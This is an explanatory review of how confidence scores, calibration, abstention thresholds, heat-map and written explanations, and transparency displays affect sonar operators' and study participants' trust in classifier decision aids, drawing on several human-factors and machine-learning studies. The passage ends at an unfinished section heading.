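A neural network's confidence score is usually its largest softmax output. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that predictions scored at 90% will be right nine times in ten. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on many days, only 70% of which turn out wet. The model is overconfident, as modern neural networks often are. It would be calibrated if it rained on 90% of those days and its other forecasts matched the weather equally well.

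Developers measure the mismatch by sorting test labels into bins according to their stated confidence. In each bin, b, they compare the average confidence with the share of labels that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more labels. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of labels in the bin and n is the total. The table works this out for 200 invented labels.

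| Average confidence | Labels | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 75% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| 55% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 point |

The weighted gaps add up to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.5 points. An operator who accepted all 100 labels shown at 95% confidence would expect five errors but get 20.

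A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a confidence score useful. An aid that is right 75% of the time and shows "75%" beside every label has an ECE of zero, but the score does not help the operator tell which labels are wrong. Because ECE is an average over all contacts, it can also hide errors on rare ones. Suppose an aid shows "90%" beside every label for 980 merchant ships and 20 submarines, and labels 892 of the ships but only eight of the submarines correctly. It is right 900 times in 1,000, so its ECE is zero, even though it mislabels 12 of the 20 submarines.

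### Temperature scaling

A common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling. The developer divides every raw score by the same number, T, before applying the softmax formula:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_n/T)).

In the earlier example of a clip labelled "cargo ship", a T of 2 would reduce cargo ship's share from 54% to 39% and tanker's from 33% to 30%. A higher T lowers the confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so the label and the aid's accuracy stay the same. Developers choose the T that makes the scores best fit the outcomes on labelled recordings kept out of the network's training.

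Ruiz, Castellote and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales*, did this for a network that listens to hydrophone recordings and assigns killer whale calls to one of five populations. Their T of 4.54 reduced the ECE from 5.9 points to 1.1. If only two classes were in contention, a correction this large would turn a confidence of 99% into 73%.

The team measured the improvement on the same recordings they used to choose T. Because they chose only one number, this probably inflated the improvement very little, but the test does not show that the scores would stay calibrated in other waters. A single T also cannot correct a network that is overconfident about tugs and underconfident about tankers.

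### Confident labels for unfamiliar objects

Temperature scaling also does not solve the problem of objects from classes the classifier was not trained on. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) explains that traditional classifiers report high confidence even for these objects, because they assign every object to one of their training classes. Softmax shares depend only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose an unfamiliar sound scores −1 for "tug" and −6 for each of four other classes. "Tug" then gets a share of 97%, the same as it would with scores of 6 and 1. The 97% means that "tug" fits much better than the alternatives, which can be true even if it fits badly.

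In the killer whale study, the network that identifies the population has no class for other sounds, so a separate network first picks out the killer whale calls. In testing, this first network mistakenly let through 1,273 clips of other sounds. Even after temperature scaling, the second network assigned 536 of them (42%) to a killer whale population with confidence above 93%.

Blair, Thompson and Robertson, in *Identifying Anomalous Objects in SAS Imagery Using Uncertainty*, studied how classifiers handle unfamiliar objects in sonar images of the seabed, using older kinds of classifier rather than neural networks. One of these, the support vector machine, draws a boundary between classes and gives more confident scores to objects further from it. An object can be far from the boundary without resembling anything in the training data. Blair and colleagues warn that classifiers can therefore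 mistake new objects for familiar ones, which adds false alarms and affects operators' trust.

Researchers trained detectors to find cones and wedges, and removed every part of the training images that contained a cylinder. All the detectors were badly overconfident on the test images. The main cause was sand ripples, which were mostly absent from the training images and have highlights and shadows like those of objects. The overconfidence therefore came mostly from unfamiliar seabed, not unfamiliar objects.

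To find the cylinders, they looked for places where the cone and wedge detectors were both unsure. They measured this with entropy:

H = −[p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2],

where p_1 and p_2 are the two detectors' probabilities. H reaches 1 when both are 50%. The team flagged regions with an H above 0.9, unless they overlapped something already detected as a cone or wedge. In one set of test images, the better method found 12 of 27 cylinders and raised 17 false flags. A simpler classifier found 24 cylinders but raised 2,804 false flags.

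The study involved no operators, and it dealt with a cylinder on the seabed rather than a moving submarine. Even with operators and submarines, the method could not flag an unfamiliar object that the detectors confidently mistake for a familiar one, because it depends on the detectors being unsure.

### Students, pilots and radar images

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested a well-calibrated display with 131 undergraduates. On each of 200 missions, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 students, the display also described the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told these students that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence,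 which matched how often the advice was right. All the students got feedback after each mission.

Confidence information brought no overall gain. Students who had it accepted 89% of correct advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students without it. The students who had the information did use it, as the following table shows.

| | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
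|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |

When the aid showed low confidence, the students relied less on its advice, so they caught more errors but also rejected more correct advice. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. (Showing more of the aid's reasoning, which the experiment also tested, did improve their decisions.) Bartlett and McCarley likewise found no benefit from graded cues in their dot task.

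Signal detection theory suggests that even an ideal user would have gained little from the confidence display. The students were right about 83% of the time in practice without the aid. Someone with that ability could reach about 86.5% with an aid that is right 75% of the time, and about 88% if the display also separated advice that is right 90% of the time from advice that is right 60% of the time. To gain the extra 1.5 points, they would have to accept almost all high-confidence advice, including more than half of the wrong advice. The students treated low-confidence advice almost ideally but relied too little on high-confidence advice. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they would not be in a submarine hunt.

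In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also had a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. Tatasciore and colleagues report that these pilots were also less prone to follow wrong advice, but that many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

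In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) recruited 115 students and analysed the results of 106. They searched simulated radar images for enemy soldiers and vehicles, and each image disappeared after one second. For 80 of the students, an aid then either reported that a target could be present, with a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%, or gave no advice. The percentage was the true chance that the image contained a target, so 25% was useful evidence that there was no target, while 50% was no evidence either way.

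The students' average trust in the advice was lowest at 25% (2.5 out of 5) and highest at 75% (3.1). Many wrote that they thought the aid was wrong at the two lower levels. They seem to have taken a low chance of a target as a sign that the aid was poor.

Participants' answers followed the confidence scores more closely than their trust did: they reported a target on 36%, 54% and 75% of images as the score rose. Matching the score in this way is inefficient. At a score of 75%, someone with no other evidence who always says "target" is right 75% of the time, while someone who says it on a random 75% of images is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). False alarms also rose with the score, from 36% of target-free images to 63%.

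Spain found that the aided students were no more sensitive than the 26 who worked alone, with a d′ of 0.29 against 0.31. But Spain calculated d′ separately at each confidence level, so the images in each calculation all had the same score. The d′ values therefore could not show the score's main benefit, which was separating images that probably contained a target from those that probably did not.

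### Why the results differ

The three experiments tested quite different things.

| | Tatasciore and colleagues | McGuirl and Sarter | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Same aid, no confidence shown | Told overall reliability only | No aid |
| Lowest score | Advice right 60% of the time | Advice right 25% of the time | Target present 25% of the time |
| Highest score | Advice right 90% of the time | Advice right 89% of the time | Target present 75% of the time |
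| Ways to check the advice | All the facts, for up to 25 seconds | The aircraft's response | A noisy image, seen for one second |

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice in the pilots' experiment was wrong three times out of four. With two options, always rejecting such advice gives the right answer 75% of the time. Rejecting it would have been a mistake in the students' task, where low-confidence advice was still right 60% of the time. It would also work poorly for a classifier with many classes. If the display reads "cargo ship, 39%", the label is probably wrong, but no other label is more likely to be right.

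The students could also check every recommendation, so they needed the score less. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms have helped in experiments where people had a second task and perhaps less time to check. A sonar operator searching dozens of beams is more like those people, which is a reason to expect the score to help more at sea than it helped the students.

Confidence displays may also help less in sonar. Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the confidence levels to missions at random, so low-confidence missions were no harder for the students than others. In sonar, a faint contact is likely to both lower the classifier's confidence and weaken the operator's own evidence, so the display would prompt the operator to check the contacts that are hardest to verify.

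Spain's results suggest a further difficulty when targets are rare. In the earlier example, with one submarine per 100 contacts, a well-calibrated alert would show only 6%, and an operator might take the low number as a sign of a bad aid and dismiss the alert. Spain suggests reversing low scores, so that "25% target" becomes "75% no target", but warns that people are bad at interpreting negative phrasing. A submarine alert would then read "94% no submarine", which seems even more likely to make the operator ignore the contact. "Six times the usual chance" might work better, but none of these experiments tested it.

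### Can people correct a miscalibrated score?

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to allow for a misleading confidence score. Their 200 online participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants had to judge from the confidence alone whether the AI was right. They got feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed. In the overconfident group, for example, a score of about 75% meant that the AI was as likely to be wrong as right.

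| Confidence scores | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high scores meant probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the people who had them did not learn to use them. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the formula

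log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)],

where c is the stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. The person's baseline trust is b, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. After each trial, the person adjusts both in proportion to their surprise, much as in the delta rule. With two classes, temperature scaling is the same formula with b = 0 and w = 1/T, so these people were learning to do roughly what a developer does with T. Sonar operators would find this harder, because they often never learn what a contact was and because the distortion may change with the waters.

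Calibrating the scores does not ensure that people use them well either. In one of two experiments by Nizri and colleagues, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration did not change how much they said they trusted the model, and it was not enough to bring their decisions into line with the forecasts. Their decisions matched the forecasts better when the researchers also adjusted the displayed probabilities for the way people perceive them. According to the formula they used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%, so the display should show about 90% when the true chance is 79%.

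Exaggerating the displayed confidence made decisions follow the forecasts more closely, but the researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better. On a ship, an exaggerated number could mislead anyone who took it literally, such as an officer combining it with reports from other sensors. Li and Steyvers's results also suggest that operators who got regular feedback would learn to recognize the exaggeration.

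### An aid that can answer "unknown"

Instead of showing a doubtful label with a low score, an aid can withhold the label and answer "unknown". Researchers call this abstention. The best threshold depends on the cost of checking a contact, k, and the harm from accepting a wrong label, h. If a check always finds the right answer, the aid should give a label only when its calibrated confidence, p, satisfies

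p > 1 − k/h.

If a wrong label is 20 times as costly as a check, the threshold is 95%.

Ruiz and colleagues chose their threshold differently, using recordings in which experts had assigned some killer whale calls to a population but left others unassigned. They picked the threshold that gave the largest difference between the shares of assigned and unassigned calls it let through. That threshold was 93.4%, and the system labels calls that score below it "Unassigned".

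On calls with a known population, the network kept 77% of its labels, and almost all of those were correct. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.958 to 0.997. But the network was right on about 96% of these calls before abstention, so roughly 85% of the labels it withheld must also have been correct. An operator who saw only "Unassigned" would lose that information.

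The threshold was much worse at blocking labels that the network should not have given. Across the recording sites, 65% of the calls that experts had left unassigned still got a label, as did the 536 clips that were not killer whales. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that users should set the threshold again for each new place, using local labelled recordings. This would be difficult for a navy entering unfamiliar waters. Nobody has tested how people work with this system.

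Harris and colleagues tested how people respond when an aid flags all its errors. In each round, 130 online participants had 18 seconds to check 15 animal pictures labelled by a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Five of the labels were wrong, and all five had a yellow border to show low confidence. For half of the participants, the classifier had labelled other small mammals as cats or dogs, and for the rest, it had confused cats with dogs.

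The first group felt they better understood how the classifier worked, but were no more willing to rely on it. They corrected an average of 4.25 of the five errors, compared with 4.57 in the other group, and were slightly faster. Some participants checked every picture anyway because they did not trust the classifier. Even flags that catch every error may therefore not save an operator much work.

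Designers of a sonar aid would also need to consider what else a contact might be. A single confidence threshold treats doubt between a cargo ship and a tanker the same as doubt between a cargo ship and a submarine. The first may not be worth an operator's time, while the second is worth checking even if "cargo ship" scores 97%. Designers could set a separate, much lower threshold for the submarine class, so that even a small chance of a submarine sends the contact to the operator. That would bring back the false alarms of a low alert threshold, and it would not help when the network confidently mistakes a submarine for something else.

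## Explaining why a contact was given its label

A score of 92% beside "cargo ship" shows the operator the aid's confidence in the label, but not which features of the sound led to it. Designers can therefore add an explanation of why the aid gave a particular contact its label. Suppose a classifier labels a contact a trawler because of a tone at 50 hertz, and the operator knows that the tone comes from a friendly ship nearby. An explanation that identifies the tone lets the operator reject the label without analysing the contact from scratch.

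An explanation of a label only works if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the label. If the classifier was responding to rain noise, an explanation that points to a 50-hertz tone will mislead the operator, however sensible it looks. Nourani (2019) notes that people's trust may depend on how appropriate a system's reasons seem to them, as well as on its accuracy. An aid with plausible but unfaithful explanations could gain trust it does not deserve.

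### How a heat map is made

Most explanations for image classifiers are heat maps, which colour each part of the image by how much it contributed to the label. Heat maps also suit passive sonar, because many sonar classifiers first turn the sound into an image called a spectrogram. *Guiding the underwater acoustic target recognition with interpretable contrastive learning* (Xie, Ren and Xu, 2024) uses class activation mapping to make heat maps of ship noise.

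Near its end, a suitable network produces a set of coarse grids, called feature maps. Each grid marks where in the spectrogram the network found a certain pattern. To score a class, the network averages each grid, multiplies the average by a weight for that class, and adds up the results. Class activation mapping leaves out the averaging, so each position keeps its own total:

heat(x) = w_1 A_1(x) + w_2 A_2(x) + … + w_n A_n(x),

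where A_1(x) to A_n(x) are the values of the feature maps at position x, and w_1 to w_n are the class's weights. Averaging the heat over the whole picture gives back the class's raw score, apart from a constant that some networks add.

Suppose a network has found a steady tone of strength 4 at low frequencies and a regular beat of strength 2 at high frequencies. For the label "tug", it gives the tone a weight of 1 and the beat a weight of 0.5. For "tanker", the weights are 0.9 and 0.2.

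| | Heat at low frequencies | Heat at high frequencies | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tug" | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| "Tanker" | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

An aid might label a contact "tug, 62%" and give a heat map showing that a low tone mattered most. If the heat map for "tanker" highlights the same tone, the operator learns which part of the signal the network used, but not why that tone favours a tug.

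On the ship recordings, the heat maps were brightest over steady low-frequency tones and over high-frequency noise that rose and fell regularly. This is reassuring because operators look for the same things on their narrowband and DEMON displays. But each column of the spectrogram covers only a twentieth of a second of sound, so its rows are 20 hertz apart. An operator who sees a bright row near 60 hertz cannot tell from it which of several close lines on a LOFARgram the network used.

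Another method, LIME, treats the classifier as a sealed box. The software divides the picture into patches, hides different combinations of them and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n,

where x_1 is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and so on. The patches with the largest weights become the bright parts of the heat map. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this to sonar images from several collections. LIME works with any classifier, but its heat map describes the simple formula, which may be a poor match for the network.

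### Whether the bright parts are the real reasons

The usual test of faithfulness is to hide the bright parts of the picture and see whether the classifier's score falls. If the score hardly changes, the classifier was probably relying on something else.

Hiding the part of a spectrogram that a heat map highlights, then checking whether the network's score falls, is harder to interpret with ship noise. A network that used a generator's 60-hertz tone may still recognise the generator from its harmonics, so the score may stay high after testers hide the tone, even though the heat map was right. Hiding part of a spectrogram also produces a picture unlike any in the training data, and the network may respond to the gap itself.

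Xie and colleagues offer less direct evidence. They built a new classifier around the two features their heat maps had highlighted. One network received a spectrogram with finer detail at low frequencies, and a second received a spectrogram with finer timing at high frequencies. The team trained the two networks together to represent the same recording in similar ways. On ShipsEar, a public collection of ship recordings, accuracy rose from 75% to 85%.

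The heat maps led to a better classifier, but the gain in accuracy is little evidence that they described the old one faithfully. When Xie and colleagues trained the two networks separately and combined their answers, accuracy reached only 79%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from training the networks together, which the team thinks kept them from fitting the peculiarities of a small dataset.

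### Mine-hunting operators with and without heat maps

Richard and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, tested whether heat maps help operators who classify images from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many pings into a detailed picture of the seabed. The operators worked without help, with a neural network's labels, and with the labels plus heat maps. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, which describes very similar tests, lists the measures as the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken and the operators' opinions.

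The heat maps did not improve the operators' classifications, and they slowed responses, though half of the operators saw some use in them. Neither paper's abstract gives the number of operators or their scores. If the group was small, the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

One likely reason for the result is that a heat map highlights a place where the operator would look anyway, since an object on the seabed usually shows up as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. The difficulty is deciding whether the object is a mine or a rock, and a coloured patch over it does not help with that. The patch also gives the operator one more thing to look at, which would explain the slower responses.

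Knowing where to look might be more useful in passive sonar. A single ship can produce up to 100 lines on a LOFARgram, and an operator who knew which few had led to the label could start with those. However, the map would need to be much more detailed than the one Xie and colleagues used, and nobody has published a test of such a map with sonar operators.

The extra time also matters more when alerts are frequent. In the earlier example with 10,000 contacts, the aid with the higher threshold flagged 1,266 of them. If reading a heat map took ten seconds, an operator who read one for every alert would spend three and a half hours reading them. Designers who only asked operators whether they found the maps useful would not learn how much time the maps took.

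Developers may benefit more than operators, because they can study many heat maps without the risk of losing a contact. *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust* (2024), a webinar on sonar images for mine hunting, presented such maps as a way to find biases in the data and the model. For example, if all the mines in a training set came from one sonar and all the rocks from another, a network could learn to tell the sonars apart by the graininess of their images. Heat maps that were bright over empty sand would expose the problem. The webinar's description also claims that these methods build trust with users, but Richard and colleagues' results show that an explanation can please some users without improving their decisions.

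### A display built from sonar analysts' own concepts

Heat maps are based on how the network processes the data, while *Feature perception in broadband sonar analysis* (McCabe and Baber, 2021) starts from how experts describe what they hear and see. McCabe and Baber used the repertory grid method to interview sonar analysts and experienced sound engineers about hydrophone recordings.

*Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (2019) explains that in a repertory-grid interview, the participant considers three items at a time and describes how two are alike and differ from the third. A sonar analyst might say that two recordings have a regular beat while the third has an irregular clank. "Regular or irregular" is then one of the concepts, or constructs, that this analyst uses to tell contacts apart. Other sets of three bring out more constructs,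 including some the analyst might not think of if asked directly. Comparing the analysts' constructs with those of sound engineers helps to separate concepts specific to sonar work from those shared by anyone with a trained ear.

McCabe and Baber used the concepts to design a display called VINAS (Visual Intelligent Narrative for Autonomous Systems). It explains an automatic classifier's decisions in the experts' terms, so an operator can judge how well the classifier is doing. In the doctoral thesis *Future human-system interaction techniques to influence perceived trust* (2024), McCabe also compared experts with novices and other submarine crew, and interviewed experts about how they deal with uncertain information.

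This approach has some theoretical support. Baber and colleagues argue that an explanation depends on common ground, meaning that the person or system giving it and the person receiving it understand the situation in similar enough terms. Whether an explanation is good also depends on the recipient's goals. A trainee may want to learn the criteria for a decision, while an analyst may just want to apply the system's recommendation. Either of them can use "regular beat" more easily than a bright patch on an unfamiliar spectrogram.

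Putting an explanation in familiar words does not make it more faithful to how the classifier chose the label. Designers could have a classifier rate each contact on concepts that sonar experts use, then choose the label from those ratings alone. The ratings would then be the actual basis for the label, though some could be wrong. Designers could instead keep an ordinary neural network and add a second program that describes the sound in the experts' terms. That program could correctly report a regular beat when the network had labelled the contact because of something else. An operator looking at the display might not be able to tell which design produced the explanation.

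### Higher trust and better-calibrated trust

McCabe tested VINAS in two experiments in which people classified contacts with the help of an automatic classifier. VINAS improved their performance and raised their trust. The thesis's abstract does not give the size of either effect or the number of participants. It also does not describe the participants' background, so it is unclear from the abstract whether trained operators would benefit as much.

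The aim was appropriate trust, so higher trust is an improvement only if people previously trusted the classifier too little. Better performance makes that more plausible but does not prove it. Suppose people use an aid to choose between two options (the figures here are invented). Without an explanation, they accept 80% of its correct advice and reject 50% of its wrong advice. An explanation makes the aid more convincing in general, so they accept 95% of its correct advice but reject only 20% of its wrong advice. The formula for the accuracy of a pair gives these results.

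| Aid is right | People's accuracy without explanation | People's accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 68% | 65% |

An experiment with the aid that is right 90% of the time would show better performance and higher trust, even though the explanation had made people worse at catching errors. If operators then used the aid in waters where it was right only 60% of the time, the same explanation would worsen their performance. With these figures, the explanation helps only while the aid is right more than two-thirds of the time.

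Researchers could rule this out by reporting the rates for correct and wrong advice separately. They could also vary the classifier's reliability and check whether trust falls when the classifier gets worse. If people using VINAS trusted the classifier more and rejected more of its wrong labels, that would be good evidence that the display does what McCabe intended.

### Written accounts of the acoustic evidence

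Some explanations are specific enough for an operator to check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, built a system that names a vessel and lists the frequencies that support the identification. It first turns eight seconds of sound into three pictures: a Mel spectrogram, a detailed picture of the tonals, and a DEMON picture of how the loudness rises and falls. A neural network analyses these for four things:

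- how fast the propeller shaft turns
- whether it is speeding up or slowing down
- how often a propeller blade passes
- which tones the machinery makes

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, then uses the network's output to write a description in a fixed format.

The team trained and tested the system on simulated recordings of four research vessels, with the following characteristics.

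| Vessel | Propeller blades | Shaft turns per second | Machinery tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oscar Dyson* | 5 | 1.55–2.25 | 120 and 240 Hz |
| *Celtic Explorer* | 5 | 2–3 | 50 and 75 Hz |
| *G.O. Sars* | 4 | 1.8–2.7 | 36 and 60 Hz |
| *Ángeles Alvariño* | 5 | 1.8–2.8 | 48 and 96 Hz |

In one example, the system identified the *Celtic Explorer* and reported that it was slowing down. It gave an average shaft frequency of 2.07 hertz, a blade frequency of 10.34 hertz, and machinery tones at 49.92 and 74.98 hertz. Dividing the blade frequency by the shaft frequency gives five blades, which rules out the *G.O. Sars*. The three remaining ships can all have a shaft frequency of 2.07 hertz, but the machinery tones fit only the *Celtic Explorer*. An operator could follow this argument and look for the same frequencies on their own ship's displays, which is not possible with a coloured patch.

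The simulation mixed the vessels' noise with real recordings of the ocean. The system named the right vessel 99.2% of the time when the vessel's noise had between a third and three times the power of the background, and 97.7% of the time when it had between a hundredth and a third. In the noisier recordings, the average shaft frequency was off by 0.013 hertz, or 0.8 turns a minute. For a ship that needs ten turns per knot, the estimated speed would be off by less than a tenth of a knot.

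These scores come from an easy version of the problem. The same four vessels appear in training and testing, so the scores measure how well the system recognises ships from its training data. With four vessels, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Real vessels also differ from simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues plan to use recordings made at sea next.

Specialised training matters. In a separate benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite, nine general-purpose audio language models tried to identify synthetic underwater sounds. The best was right 13.1% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing. Such a model could still write a fluent explanation for each wrong answer.

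### Whether the written evidence decides the name

Zhang and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation does not necessarily reflect the evidence behind a prediction. Their design is meant to prevent this by having the system state the evidence first and base its decision on that evidence alone:

sound → features → stated evidence → decision.

If the system really worked this way, its explanations would be faithful by construction. But a language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to

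P(next piece | sound, question, answer so far).

The model still has access to the sound when it chooses the vessel's name, so the name can depend on cues that the answer never mentions. In both examples printed in the paper, the name also comes before the frequencies, so the name can influence the written frequencies but not the other way around.

The system probably measured the shaft frequencies. A vessel's shaft frequency can vary by 0.7 hertz or more, so the system could not get within about a hundredth of a hertz just by knowing the name. The machinery tones are more doubtful, because each simulated vessel always has the same ones. Once the model has written "*Oscar Dyson*", it could add 120 and 240 hertz from memory. If the name were wrong, the operator might then see false evidence supporting it.

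The test results give another reason for doubt. In the noisier recordings, the neural network's score for detecting machinery tones fell from 0.89 to 0.64 out of 1, but the system named the vessel correctly almost as often. Since the propeller frequencies often fit several vessels, the system may have used something it did not report, such as the balance between tones and broadband noise, which the simulation sets differently for each vessel. Alternatively, rough traces of the machinery tones may have been enough to identify the vessel, even when the network could not place them exactly.

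Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each of the three pictures, are another way to see why it chose a label. For machinery tones, the network gave similar weight to the DEMON picture and the picture of the tonals. But a network given only the DEMON picture scored 0.31 on this task, while one given only the tonals scored 0.57. The DEMON picture may help when combined with the others, but the weights alone do not show how much.

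Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether the stated evidence is correct, but not whether it causes the decision. A direct way to test this would be to remove the machinery tones from a recording and see whether the label changes, and they describe this kind of test as future work.

They also did not test the system with operators. Some operators might check the frequencies against their own displays, while others might accept the name without checking because the numbers are so precise. Checking would matter most with a vessel the system had never encountered, which it would probably give one of its four existing names. If the reported blade frequency were seven times the shaft frequency, implying seven blades, an operator who divided one by the other would see that none of the four names could be right. If the system instead reported frequencies that matched the name, operators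 could not detect the mistake from the explanation.

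## How much of an aid's reasoning to show

Besides explaining individual labels, a display can show what the aid is looking for and what it predicts will happen next. A display's transparency is how much of all of this it shows. More transparency should make the aid's mistakes easier to spot, but it also gives the operator more to read, and a mistake may be harder to reject when it comes with reasons. In experiments on military and maritime tasks, transparency has often helped people accept good advice. There is much less evidence that it helps them reject bad advice.

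### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

Much of the military research follows a model from the US Army Research Laboratory called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency. The model has three levels, each adding to the one before. The table applies them to an imaginary sonar display for a contact that the aid has labelled a trawler.

| Level | What the display shows | Imaginary sonar display |
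|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aid's goal and the action it proposes | "Submarine search. Contact: trawler. Suggested action: go to next beam." |
| 2 | The reasons for the advice | Adds: "Tones at 50 and 100 Hz and a four-bladed propeller fit a trawler. 60 Hz tone excluded: friendly ship." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | Adds: "Should hold about 4 knots and fade within 20 minutes. Passing tanker may hide new tones." |

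The third level gives the operator something to check later. If the contact is still just as loud after 20 minutes, the label is worth rechecking.

In experiments, low transparency usually means showing only the first level, medium the first two, and high all three. Confidence scores overlap with the third level, but Tatasciore and colleagues treat them separately because a score gives the chance of an error without showing how the aid works.

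### Showing the aid's arithmetic

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested transparency in their experiment on confidence information. Students used an aid that was right 75% of the time to choose between two uninhabited vehicles. Conditions along each route, such as rain, could change a vehicle's travel time, fuel use or risk of discovery, and the map showed the size of each effect. When the aid gave wrong advice, it had either left out one of these effects or got its size wrong.

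The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the aid gave to time, fuel and discovery. The high-transparency display added bar graphs of the aid's scores for each vehicle, with a symbol and a number for every effect it had counted. If a storm added 14 minutes to a journey but the aid counted only 10, the student could find the error by comparing the number on the graph with the one on the map. If the aid had left out the storm altogether, the graph would have no storm symbol.

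Each student did 100 missions with each display.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The formula for the accuracy of a pair implies that the students chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. They were right about 83% of the time in a short practice without the aid, so the aid seems to have helped only with high transparency.

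Almost all of the gain came from accepting correct advice. Two changes probably produced this. The students became better at telling right advice from wrong, which should lead them to accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice. They also became readier to agree with the aid, which leads them to accept more of both. A rough estimate from signal detection theory is that if the students had only become better judges, they would have accepted about 89% of correct advice and rejected about 77% of wrong advice. Their greater readiness to agree therefore added about two points to the first figure and took about four from the second.

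With an aid that is right three times out of four, this gives a slight net benefit if both kinds of error matter equally. But if the wrong advice is to label a submarine a "trawler", a four-point drop in how often operators catch errors could easily outweigh the gain.

### Reliable and unreliable aids

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) used a similar task to test whether the effect of transparency depends on how reliable the aid is. They divided 193 people, mostly students, into four groups. Each group had medium or high transparency and an aid whose information was accurate on 65% or 90% of 120 missions. Participants had up to a minute per mission and got feedback after each one. They knew only roughly how reliable the aid was.

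The aid sometimes got a number wrong but still recommended the right vehicle, so participants also had to say whether its information was accurate. When the advice was correct, they scored a success only if they accepted it and correctly judged its information.

With medium transparency, participants had clearly fewer successes with the less reliable aid than with the more reliable one, but with high transparency the difference was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the under-reliance that an unreliable aid usually causes, because people could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of going by the aid's record. This is plausible, but accepting the right vehicle while overlooking a harmless error in the numbers also counted as a failure, so some of the benefit may have come from better checking of the numbers rather than greater willingness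 to take good advice.

Participants given high transparency rejected 76% of wrong recommendations when the aid was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. With the 90% reliable aid, participants given medium transparency rejected 67% of wrong recommendations, so the extra detail made little difference.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stopped examining the details once they learned the aid was usually right. Decisions were fastest with the reliable aid and high transparency, which fits this idea, but the experiment did not record where people looked. The drop from 76% to 65% is also uncertain, because the more reliable aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations, and an overall test across the four groups found no significant effect on how often people rejected wrong advice.

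If sonar operators behave similarly, a transparent display would help them most in waters where the classifier performs poorly. Where it is usually right, operators may stop reading the reasons before it mislabels a submarine.

### Information without a recommendation

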